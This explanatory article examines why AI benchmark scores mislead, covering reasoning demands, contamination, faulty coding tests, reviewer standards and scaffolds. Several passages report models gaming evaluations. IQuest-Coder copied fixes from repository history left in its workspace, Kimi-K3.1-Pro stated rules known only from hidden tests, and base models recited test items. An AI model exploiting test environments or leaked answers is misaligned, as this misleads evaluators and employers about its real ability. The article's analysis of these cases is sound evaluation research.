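| Benchmark | Score | Typical level of reasoning demands | Main knowledge required |
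|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | 0 to 2 | Elementary |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Mostly 3, some 4 | Mathematics |
| GPQA | 59.1% | About 3 | Expert science |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Mostly 4, a few 5 | Mathematics |

Someone who saw only one of these scores might conclude that the model reasons very well, based on the first, or that it can barely reason, based on the last. The model's ability was between 4.2 and 4.5 on the three reasoning scales, far above the demands of GSM8K and close to those of OlymMATH Hard. A model's success rate falls fastest when a task's demands are near its ability, so a moderate increase in demands there causes a large drop. Zhou and colleagues note that much weaker or much stronger models may lose fewer than 10 points between the two OlymMATH sets.

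The ability scores don't fully explain the 13.3%, though. On its own, an ability above 4 would suggest that the model should solve at least half the problems at level 4. The model may do worse than that because olympiad problems make several heavy demands at once, and it can fail by falling short on any of them.

GPQA shows how the knowledge a test requires affects a model's score. Its questions need no more reasoning than those in OlymMATH Easy, but they cover expert-level biology, physics and chemistry. The model's scores on the two tests are almost equal, but GPQA is multiple choice with four options, so guessing can raise its score. If the model guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew only about 45% of the answers on GPQA.

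Public debate over whether AI models can reason has drawn opposite conclusions from different tests. In 2022 and 2023, influential papers used GSM8K and similar tests to argue that models could reason. In 2025, another group tested models on the six proof problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, most of which have reasoning demands of 4 or 5. Only one model scored above 20%, and the researchers concluded that current systems were inadequate for rigorous proofs. Zhou and colleagues argue that both conclusions can be correct because the tests require different levels of reasoning. They suggest asking how much a model can reason instead of whether it can.

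A test can be harder without demanding more reasoning. RIMO, another olympiad benchmark, has one set of problems with numerical answers and another that requires step-by-step proofs. Models score lower on the proofs, which the RIMO paper attributes to weak mathematical reasoning. But the proofs also demand more writing and comprehension, and the grader stops at the first faulty step, which penalises long answers in the same way as bundling.

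This account explains disagreements about scores well, but it doesn't determine what should count as reasoning, such as whether a correct answer recalled from training data qualifies.

### How benchmark creators support their claims

The ADeLe study covers only 20 benchmarks. Bean and colleagues looked for similar weaknesses in a much larger sample by reviewing the papers that introduced the benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. A team of 29 expert reviewers then selected and assessed 445 articles.

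About 78% of the articles defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of these definitions were contested. Some 61% treated what they were measuring as a combination of several abilities, so a single average could hide very different strengths. Sampling was often weak. At least 27% used convenience samples, meaning whatever data was easy to obtain, and 12.3% used nothing else. Only 17.1% chose any items at random from a defined set. Without a deliberate sample, an evaluator has little reason to expect the test's mix of difficulties, q(d), to resemble the mix in any other setting.

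Just over half the articles (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

The percentages are approximate. Most articles had only one main reviewer, and in a sample of 46 that were reviewed twice, agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it weighted obscure and famous benchmarks equally. It can show that many creators gave little support for their claims, but a poorly justified benchmark might still predict performance on new tasks well.

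A benchmark's validity can depend on what people claim it measures. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but they want more clarity when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning.

### Can a mixed test still rank models?

Developers mainly need rankings, and a mixed test may still provide good ones. Zhou and colleagues accept that average accuracy is somewhat useful for choosing between models. This use is safe when one model does at least as well as another on every kind of item, because the formula then gives it at least as high a score on any mix of those items. If each model is better on some kinds, their ranking can depend on the mix. The two models in the earlier example tie at 76% on one test and are 18 points apart on the other.

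Differences in model size may make the first case common. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports that when researchers use standard statistical methods to extract the abilities behind benchmark scores on a large public leaderboard, the dominant factor appears to be a stand-in for model size. If larger models are better at nearly everything, even a badly labelled test will usually rank them first.

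The rankings in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* fit this explanation. They cover 53 models, the smallest with half a billion parameters and the largest open one with 685 billion. For capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning, rankings from tests of different abilities often agreed as closely as rankings from tests of the same ability. Safety tests were less consistent, and their rankings often agreed only weakly even between tests meant to measure the same thing.

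As with ImageNet, making a test harder can leave the models' ranking unchanged. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tested language models that judge other models' answers, and measured how consistent their verdicts were when the two answers swapped places. Adding misleading cues to one benchmark lowered the scores but produced exactly the same ranking. Rankings on measures related to the content of the answers were only partly preserved.

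*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared how models ranked on commonsense tests with how they ranked on the tasks those tests might help predict. Rankings carried over much less well, with models typically moving six or seven places. Shuffling a list at random moves each entry by about a third of the list's length on average, so a shift of that size among 20 models would be no better than chance. Some of the models were from 2022 and 2023 and had no training in following instructions, which may have made their results more erratic.

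The mix of tasks is most likely to change the ranking when models have similar average scores but different strengths. In Zhou and colleagues' results, the small DeepSeek model scored 69.8% across all 16,108 items and Llama-3.1-405B scored 68.3%. Knowledge mostly increased with model size, while training in step-by-step reasoning improved logic and mathematics. More factual questions would therefore probably favour Llama, and more logic problems the DeepSeek model.

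## How familiarity with a test inflates the score

A different mix of items can change a model's average score even if its success rate at each level of difficulty stays the same. Familiarity with a test raises those success rates. A model that has practised on a test's items will solve them more often than equally difficult items it has never seen. In effect, it has two success rates at each level of difficulty, and only the lower one, for unseen items, is useful for predicting results on new items.

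Suppose 30% of a test's items are familiar to a model, and it solves 95% of those and 60% of the rest. Its score is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% = 70.5%. On new items of the same difficulty it would score 60%, so familiarity has added 10.5 points. In general, the inflation is the share of familiar items multiplied by the difference between the two success rates. With the same share of familiar items, a stronger model that solves 95% of them and 90% of new ones would gain only 1.5 points. A small inflation can therefore mean either that few items were familiar or that the model would have solved most of the familiar ones anyway.

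### How a test becomes familiar

*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. Developers collect much of this data from the web, where many benchmarks and their answers are public. They commonly search the data for long strings of words that also appear in the test, and remove any matches. This search misses a related problem, which *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes in its classification of the ways test material reaches a model. A newly written question may be based on a source in the model's training data, so the model can recall the answer even though the question never leaked.

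Developers can also train a model on material made to resemble a test, such as similar problems or exercises in its answer format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and uses "benchleaking" for cases where test items enter the training data. Practice on similar problems may teach a model something useful, but the benefit can be limited to problems in the style of the test. This makes the inflation hard to detect, because the model may also do better on new items written in that style.

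A score can rise without any change in the training data if developers repeatedly use the test to choose between models or settings. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 500 items, and each version would solve 60% of all items of that kind. Chance typically shifts each score by about 2.2 points, so the best of the 20 will score about 64% on average if their errors are independent. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same items, so the inflation is usually smaller. Searching the training data for test items can't reveal it.

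*CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking models on freshly generated questions, includes an experiment on the effect of memorisation alone. The researchers trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorise 200 public science questions, and compared it with OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o-mini:

| Model | 200 public questions | 100 new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B before the training | 62.5% | 53% |
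| Qwen2.5-0.5B after the training | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5% | 81% |

The small model beat GPT-4o-mini on the questions it had memorised and lost on the new ones, though a seven-point lead on 100 questions could be chance. Before the training, the small model already scored about 10 points lower on the new questions, so the researchers attribute only 16 points of the later 26-point gap to memorisation. The training also raised its score on new questions by 21 points, so memorising the test evidently taught it something that helped with new questions too, perhaps just how to answer in the right format.

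### Rebuilding a test

The main way to detect familiarity is to write new test items by the original procedure and see whether scores fall. The comparison is fair only if the new items are as difficult as the old ones, which is hard to ensure.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new images from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied the original ImageNet images. They chose images uploaded in a similar period and paid online workers to check them using instructions that closely matched the originals. They also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a test with much smaller images, using 2,000 new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet test and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test.

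Recht and colleagues concluded that scores dropped probably because the new images were slightly harder, rather than because researchers had spent almost a decade tuning and selecting models on the original tests. If repeated selection had caused the drops, it should have inflated later models' scores more, and their lead over earlier models should have shrunk on the new images. Instead, their lead grew, with each extra point on the original test corresponding to about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images. Recht and colleagues couldn't, however, exclude the possibility that selection had inflated every score by the same amount.

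Small choices in building the test had a large effect on scores. The researchers had recorded what share of workers picked each image as an example of its category. The models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original test when the images were ones that 73% of workers picked on average, but 2.1 points higher when 93% did, even though the images in both sets were correctly labelled. A drop on a rebuilt test is therefore weak evidence that familiarity inflated the original score, unless the researchers have checked that the new items are no harder.

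Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) made such checks in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, when they rebuilt GSM8K for the data company Scale AI. Human writers produced 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The researchers matched the two sets on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. Other people asked to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 22% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 old ones. Two language models trained on data older than GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

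Some models still scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every model size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong models can solve the problems whether or not they have seen them. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and that its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. Even the models with large drops hadn't merely memorised answers. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

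Contamination explains only part of these drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a sign that they had trained on it, tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One model with a large drop, Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded steps of reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this revealed the correct steps without including the problems themselves. The Llemma models, by contrast, had almost no drop even though their training data contained a few GSM8K problems.

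### Changing the names and numbers

Altering existing problems takes less work than writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with 50 different sets of names and numbers. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was higher than the typical score on the altered ones. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and larger for models such as Gemma 2 9B. Changing the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers did.

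This paper's best-known figure, a drop of up to 65%, comes from a separate test that adds an irrelevant clause to each problem. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis for three days, and five of them are smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted those five from the total. This drop can't measure familiarity, because the clause changes what a model has to do. Most models' performance didn't recover even when they were given eight worked examples of the same problem with different numbers and without the clause.

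Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment with 20 of the original open models. They objected that 50 versions of one problem aren't 50 independent problems, and used a statistical model that allows for this. Only eight of the 20 AI models then showed a significant change. The altered problems also contained larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep them in a similar range. The harder arithmetic accounted for the change in half of those eight models.

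This weakens the claim that the models had merely matched familiar patterns, but it doesn't show that familiarity had no effect. With only 100 original problems, a model that solves 85% has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, so the experiment could easily miss a small drop. The similar results across 21 models are also not fully independent evidence, because all the models took the same 100 problems. If those had easier numbers than the altered versions, every model would tend to do worse on the altered ones.

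### Whether newer models show the same drops

Changes in wording now seem to matter less for strong models on grade-school mathematics. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strengths, to the same 100 problems. The stronger models coped with most changes in format and wording. They did badly when a change made a problem impossible to answer, but recognising such a problem is a different task from solving an ordinary one.

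Leading models still show signs of having seen public tests. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could fill in missing parts of test items when those parts were hard to guess without having seen the items. All three succeeded much less often on newly generated items than on existing benchmarks. This suggests that the models had seen the existing benchmarks, but it doesn't show how many points that added to their scores.

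Larger drops appear in programming. Qin and colleagues compared 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE with MaxxBench versions that change the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the changes are as small as requiring lowercase filenames. But the researchers don't report checking, as was done for GSM1k, that people find the changed tasks as hard as the originals, so the drops may reflect extra difficulty as well as familiarity.

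Qin and colleagues also looked for knowledge that a model could hardly have obtained from the task itself. They used Terminal-Bench 4.0, which grades agents with hidden tests. Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests while working on nine of 63 tasks, whereas its predecessor, Kimi-K3, did so on one. A language model did the counting. When the researchers prompted Kimi-K3.1-Pro for the instructions to a task about four-part harmony, it listed the vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. It may have guessed some rules, since choirs have conventional ranges, but the increase over Kimi-K3 is harder to explain by guessing alone.

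The clearest evidence of contamination concerns base models, which haven't yet had the later training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave four of them a test question and let them continue writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers. It even reproduced a misspelling of "example" from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The researchers counted only items that a model reproduced in full, including the answer, and then recalculated the scores with those items marked wrong:

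| Base model | Share of HumanEval recited | Average on 20 benchmarks | Average with recited items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The last column is too low as a forecast for new items, because a model might have solved many of the recited items without having seen them. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2% to 17.2% under this rule. But it recited 80.1% of the problems, so it must have solved about 86% of those it didn't recite, compared with 92% of those it did. The 86% may be too high, since a model can have trained on an item without reciting it. Finding the true figure would require testing the model on new problems.

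### Faulty items in coding tests

Familiarity is especially hard to separate from ability when a test has faulty items. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code, and the project's own tests determine whether the change works. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that 93 software developers helped select the problems and that three of them reviewed each one. Epoch earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

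OpenAI, which helped create this version of the test in 2024, abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and serious faults turned up in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description didn't mention, such as a function called "get_annotation", so they rejected correct solutions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

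The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose because a model often failed them, and it amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. Models near that limit could get much better at programming but gain few points.

A model familiar with the material a test was built from can fill in details that the problem descriptions leave out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which would add about 6 points to its score. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. Familiarity with the software was enough to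 supply the detail, whether or not the benchmark itself was in the model's training data.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems over up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed some of them, so OpenAI checked the strongest cases for leaks. The published examples are good evidence that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI did not estimate how much of each model's score depended on it.

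OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. By then, the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, but this is based on its own audit, and the company competes on this benchmark. The engineers also saw only the flagged tasks, so the rest may have faults too.

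Faulty tests can raise scores as well as lower them. The engineers found that 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The model with the best score, 80.3%, must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. It may have benefited from lenient tests, guessed the unstated requirements or remembered them.

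The two kinds of fault can partly cancel out in the average. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible to pass, 10% accept any answer, and the rest are sound. A model that solves 80% of the sound tasks scores 70%, and one that solves 60% of them scores 55%. Both scores are too low, and the gap between the models shrinks from 20 points to 15. Correcting the scores requires knowing which tasks are impossible and which accept any answer.

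### When rankings survive

Even when scores fall, the order of the models often holds, as it did on the rebuilt ImageNet test, and this may be enough for developers who only need a ranking. Each model's new score on that test was roughly 1.11 times its old score, minus 20.2 points. For ResNet-152, which scored 78.3% on the old images, this formula gives 66.7%, and its actual score was 67.0%. An evaluator could use the formula to forecast another model's score on the new images, but Recht and colleagues could only derive it after testing many models on those images.

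The models keep the same ranking if familiarity helps them all by similar amounts. In the example at the start of this section, a model that solves 60% of new items scores 70.5%. A better model that solves 65% of new items, and is equally familiar with the test, scores 74%, so it still ranks first. If the better model has never seen the items, it scores 65% and ranks below the weaker model.

The ImageNet models were a favourable case because they largely learned from the same public training images, whereas language models differ in their training data. On GSM1k, some models lost up to 8 points and others lost none, which is enough to change the order of models with similar scores. ERNIE falls from first to last among the four base models when the items it recited are counted as wrong, although that rule exaggerates the change.

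Kimi-K3.1-Pro scored higher than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on both the original and the altered coding tasks, so a firm choosing between them would have picked the same model from either set of scores. But Kimi failed 16% of the original tasks and 32% of the altered ones. A firm that used the original score to decide how many engineers it needed to correct the model's mistakes would have planned for half as many mistakes as Kimi made on the altered tasks.

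## What changes when a test gives way to real work

A model can do much worse at a job than on a test even if it never saw the test in training and every item is sound. The job may come with vaguer instructions, more files to search and a stricter judge. It may also be more forgiving, because people at work can usually ask questions and correct their mistakes. As a forecast, a test score can therefore be too high or too low:

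| Condition | Typical test | Typical job | The score is too high if | The score is too low if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | One complete prompt | Goals that people clarify as they go | The model would misjudge what people want | The prompt is ambiguous and the model can't ask |
| Context | Only the relevant files | Many files, most of them irrelevant | The model would miss or misread important files | The test omits background that a worker would have |
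| Judgement | Automatic checks | A reviewer or client | The checks miss serious faults | The checks reject useful work |
| Feedback | One attempt | Comments and revisions | Early mistakes would spoil later work | The model could fix its mistakes after comments |
| Scaffold | The evaluator's choice | The employer's choice | The evaluator tuned the scaffold to the test | The scaffold lacks useful tools |

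### Instructions and context

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, tests models on professional work from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy, and gives them almost everything they need. In one task, the model has to prepare a quote as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer. It receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and can look up the relevant health standards on the web. A real account manager might first have to find out which price list is current and what colleagues have already promised the client.

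*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares GDPval with two similar tests. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) consists of finished freelance projects, mostly in design, video and other media. It also supplies all the necessary material, which is fairly realistic because freelancers usually know little about a client's business beyond the brief. APEX-Agents tests work in banking, consulting and law, and gives the model many files it doesn't need. For example, a model asked whether a data breach involved personal data under European law has to work in a file system that also contains another client's documents and privacy laws from elsewhere.

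*APEX-Agents* (2026) had professionals create its test files by carrying out whole projects in assigned roles, such as partner or associate. AutomationBench, one of several tests of professional work listed in *ShellBench* (2026), adds traps by including misleading records in its simulated business software. Workspace-Bench does so by keeping several old versions of some files.

When a test supplies only the relevant material, its scores will usually overstate how well a model would do in jobs where it has to find that material itself. Incomplete instructions can make scores too low. Some of the faulty SWE-bench problems described earlier required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, and a developer doing real work could have asked about it. A test may also leave out a company's policies and habits, which an employer could describe to the model in advance.

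The date of a test can affect how hard its tasks are. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of GDPval tasks assume a date that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still to come. A model tested later can look up what happened, which makes the task easier than it was for the person who first did it.

### What human reviewers reject

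SWE-bench Verified relies on automatic tests, but in a real project, maintainers read each proposed change, called a pull request (PR), and decide whether to merge it into the main version of the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares these two standards.

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the Python testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The changes came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change. They either accepted the change or asked for revisions and gave a reason. They didn't have their projects' usual automatic checks, but METR told them to ignore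 missing tests, which favoured the models.

Maintainers don't always agree about which solutions are good enough to merge, so METR also gave them 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%.

On this adjusted scale, merge rates were on average 24.2 points below the automatic scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply these averages:

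| Measure | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| Passed the automatic tests | 58% |
| Accepted by maintainers | 23% |
| Accepted, after adjustment for disagreement | 33% |

METR concludes that maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after the adjustment. The averages in the table put the share at about 42%. This estimate is uncertain partly because the 68% comes from only 47 solutions, and METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty from that small sample. If the true acceptance rate for such solutions is anywhere from 55% to 81%, maintainers would reject between about 28% and 51% of the changes that pass the tests.

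Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, even though they had passed the tests. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. GPT-5 wrote clearly worse code than the Claude models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the automatic scores clearly improved, but the share of changes that maintainers accepted hardly rose. Many solutions went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code.

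A second measure makes it less likely that the maintainers were rejecting good work over trivial faults. METR also counted a change as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human solutions met this standard, but the models' scores on this measure were still only about half their automatic scores.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the automatic tests. It checked a few such changes, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one of those problems. OpenAI's audit found many more tests that reject correct solutions, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller than 24 points.

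The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest changes, so that figure may partly reflect that reviewer's standards. An employer can't subtract 24 points from a coding score to predict how much of a model's work its own engineers will accept.

To show how much the standard matters, METR converted the results into *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the automatic tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are rough because the benchmark's problems don't vary much in length.

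### Feedback

The models in METR's study had only one attempt at each problem. Human developers usually revise their work after review, and the human solutions in the comparison were final versions. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults.

A single round of comments could close much of the gap. Suppose a model passes the tests on 58 problems out of 100 and maintainers accept 33 of those solutions. If the model could fix half of the other 25 after one round of comments, maintainers would accept about 45 in total. METR didn't test this, so the true gain might be much larger or smaller.

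Revision also takes reviewers' time, which a success rate doesn't measure. In early 2025, when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly with AI. That result is old now, but it shows that a model can solve many test problems and still not save time. METR suggests comparing how long people and AI agents take to produce a finished change, including revisions.

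GDPval, RLI and APEX-Agents also give the model a single prompt and grade whatever it returns. Their scores therefore understate how useful the model is to an employee who checks a draft and asks for corrections. They are a better guide for an employer who wants to hand over whole assignments and use the results without checking them.

### The scaffold

An AI agent is a model combined with a *scaffold* (or harness), the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives the range of scores in this comparison as about 55% to 72%.

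The best scaffold depends on the purpose of the test. Epoch recommends a standard one to compare models, and a leading product such as Claude Code to find out how much a model can do. A scaffold adapted to each model makes comparisons harder, and its designers may end up tuning it to the test. An employer who wants to forecast a model's results at work should test it in the scaffold the staff will use.

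A poor scaffold can make a capable model look weak. RLI tests models on work that professionals do in programs such as Photoshop, but one of its scaffolds runs on Linux, where Photoshop doesn't work, so models use less capable software. The first evaluations also had a one-hour limit. RLI's creators later extended the limit and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%, so the original restrictions explain little of the low scores. APEX-Agents gives models 79 tools, many of which only repackage standard Python software. Brand and Burnham suspect that models would do better using that software directly.

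In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tested many combinations of model and scaffold on professional projects. GPT-5.5 completed between 19.1% and 24.0% of the tasks in five scaffolds, and Claude Opus 4.7 between 13.2% and 20.4% in three. They estimate that the choice of model made about three times as much difference as the choice between well-built scaffolds. But some combinations worked badly. GPT-5.4 completed 20.5% of the tasks in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, and only 7.2% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

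A model's score also depends on which company runs it. GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on the GPQA-Diamond science questions through some providers and under 40% through others. Epoch found that some providers returned errors or cut answers short, and it counted these as failures in its experiment. A firm that buys access from the same provider may run into the same faults, but for anyone else the low score is a poor measure of the model's ability.

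Faults in the test environment can also raise scores. The coding model IQuest-Coder beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench after someone left the project's later history in its workspace. The model copied existing solutions from that history, which a developer facing a new bug couldn't do.

### Tests built from long, messy work

In 2026, several organisations released tests with longer assignments and more material to search. AA-Briefcase, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, simulates projects lasting several weeks, in which models have to work through thousands of messages, meeting transcripts and data files. GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November, places models in simulated workplaces in eleven fields and usually allows eight hours for each task. Under30CEO reports that in one finance task, a model has to search about 2,000 files on the purchase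 of a snack company.

Agents' Last Exam, led by the University of California, Berkeley, uses projects that more than 250 professionals had already completed. Models receive the original material and have to produce the finished result, such as a financial workbook or instructions for a cutting machine. These tests have much lower top scores than GDPval:

| Test | Material supplied | What counts as success | Best score |
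|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Almost everything needed | Experts like the result at least as much as a professional's | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Relevant and irrelevant files | The answer meets a written rubric, as judged by AI | 30% (February 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Files and software for a finished project | Full marks, mostly from automatic checks | 24.0% |
| GDPx | A simulated workplace | A single attempt passes | 12% |
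| AA-Briefcase | Thousands of scattered files | Every criterion met | 3% |

The Berkeley figure is for GPT-5.5 in Codex. An earlier version of the paper gave 26.2%, the figure in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026). Newer models may have passed GPT-5.5's result, since OpenAI used the test to promote GPT-5.6. Claude Fable 5 holds the AA-Briefcase record at about three of 91 tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Claude Opus 5.5 has the best overall score on GDPx.

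Test scores aren't directly comparable, because some tests give no credit for nearly complete work. MKA, a test listed in *ShellBench*, has 14,284 criteria for 200 professional tasks, or about 71 per task. A model that met each criterion 95% of the time, with independent errors, would meet all 71 on only about 3% of tasks. A client might reject work that misses a few criteria or correct it in ten minutes, depending on which ones it missed. On the easiest tasks in Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 in Codex earned 64.7% of the marks on average but full marks on only 38.1% of tasks.

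Scores on legal work depend heavily on the choice of test. Nearly every model scored zero on the legal tasks in GDPx. On Harvey LAB, a test of 1,749 legal tasks that also grades finished documents, Mercor lists a best score of 27.4%, with a margin of 5.4 points. Neither result alone reliably predicts how a model would perform at a particular law firm.

A large collection of documents doesn't always lead to low scores. In τ³-Banking, models handle customer-service cases using 700 connected policy documents, and the best score in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* is 59.8%. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists 52.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of following a 100-page company handbook. These tasks may be easier because the model has written policies to follow. On AA-Briefcase, even strong models miss details that they could find only by combining several sources.

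Sun and colleagues made a closer comparison by keeping the model and scaffold the same. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done through text commands, but 23.3% on the part of Agents' Last Exam that can also be done that way. The Agents' Last Exam tasks are also longer and require more specialist knowledge, so messy context can't explain the whole difference. The researchers found that about three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures in Claude Code came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. A cleaner test of context's effect would give a model the same assignment twice, once with only the relevant files and once with the whole archive.

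Many of the organisations behind these tests have a commercial interest in the results. OpenAI sells the models it evaluates on GDPval. Mercor, which created APEX-Agents, supplies experts to AI developers, and Surge AI sells data to those developers. Both companies can gain business when tests expose weaknesses in models, since developers may pay for expert help to fix them. SemiAnalysis obtained the GDPx tasks from 14 specialist data partners.

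This interest matters for a newer comparison, in which Mercor extended GDPval with tasks it keeps private:

| Model | Public GDPval tasks | Mercor's version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |

Fable 5 scores lowest on the public tasks and highest on Mercor's. The other models may have benefited more from familiarity with the public tasks, or Mercor's tasks may require different strengths. Mercor's tasks may also be harder, so familiarity may not explain the whole drop of 13 to 27 points.

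### Sampling from the work itself

The most direct way to forecast results on a job is to give the model a random sample of past assignments from that job. The sample will have roughly the right mix of difficulties even if the evaluator doesn't know what makes an assignment hard. If the test conditions, including the files, scaffold and reviewers, also match those of the job, the success rate on the sample is a fair estimate for similar future work.

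A small sample gives only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If a model succeeds on 60% of 50 assignments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%. That may be enough to reject the model for unsupervised work, but the interval is too wide for a precise budget.

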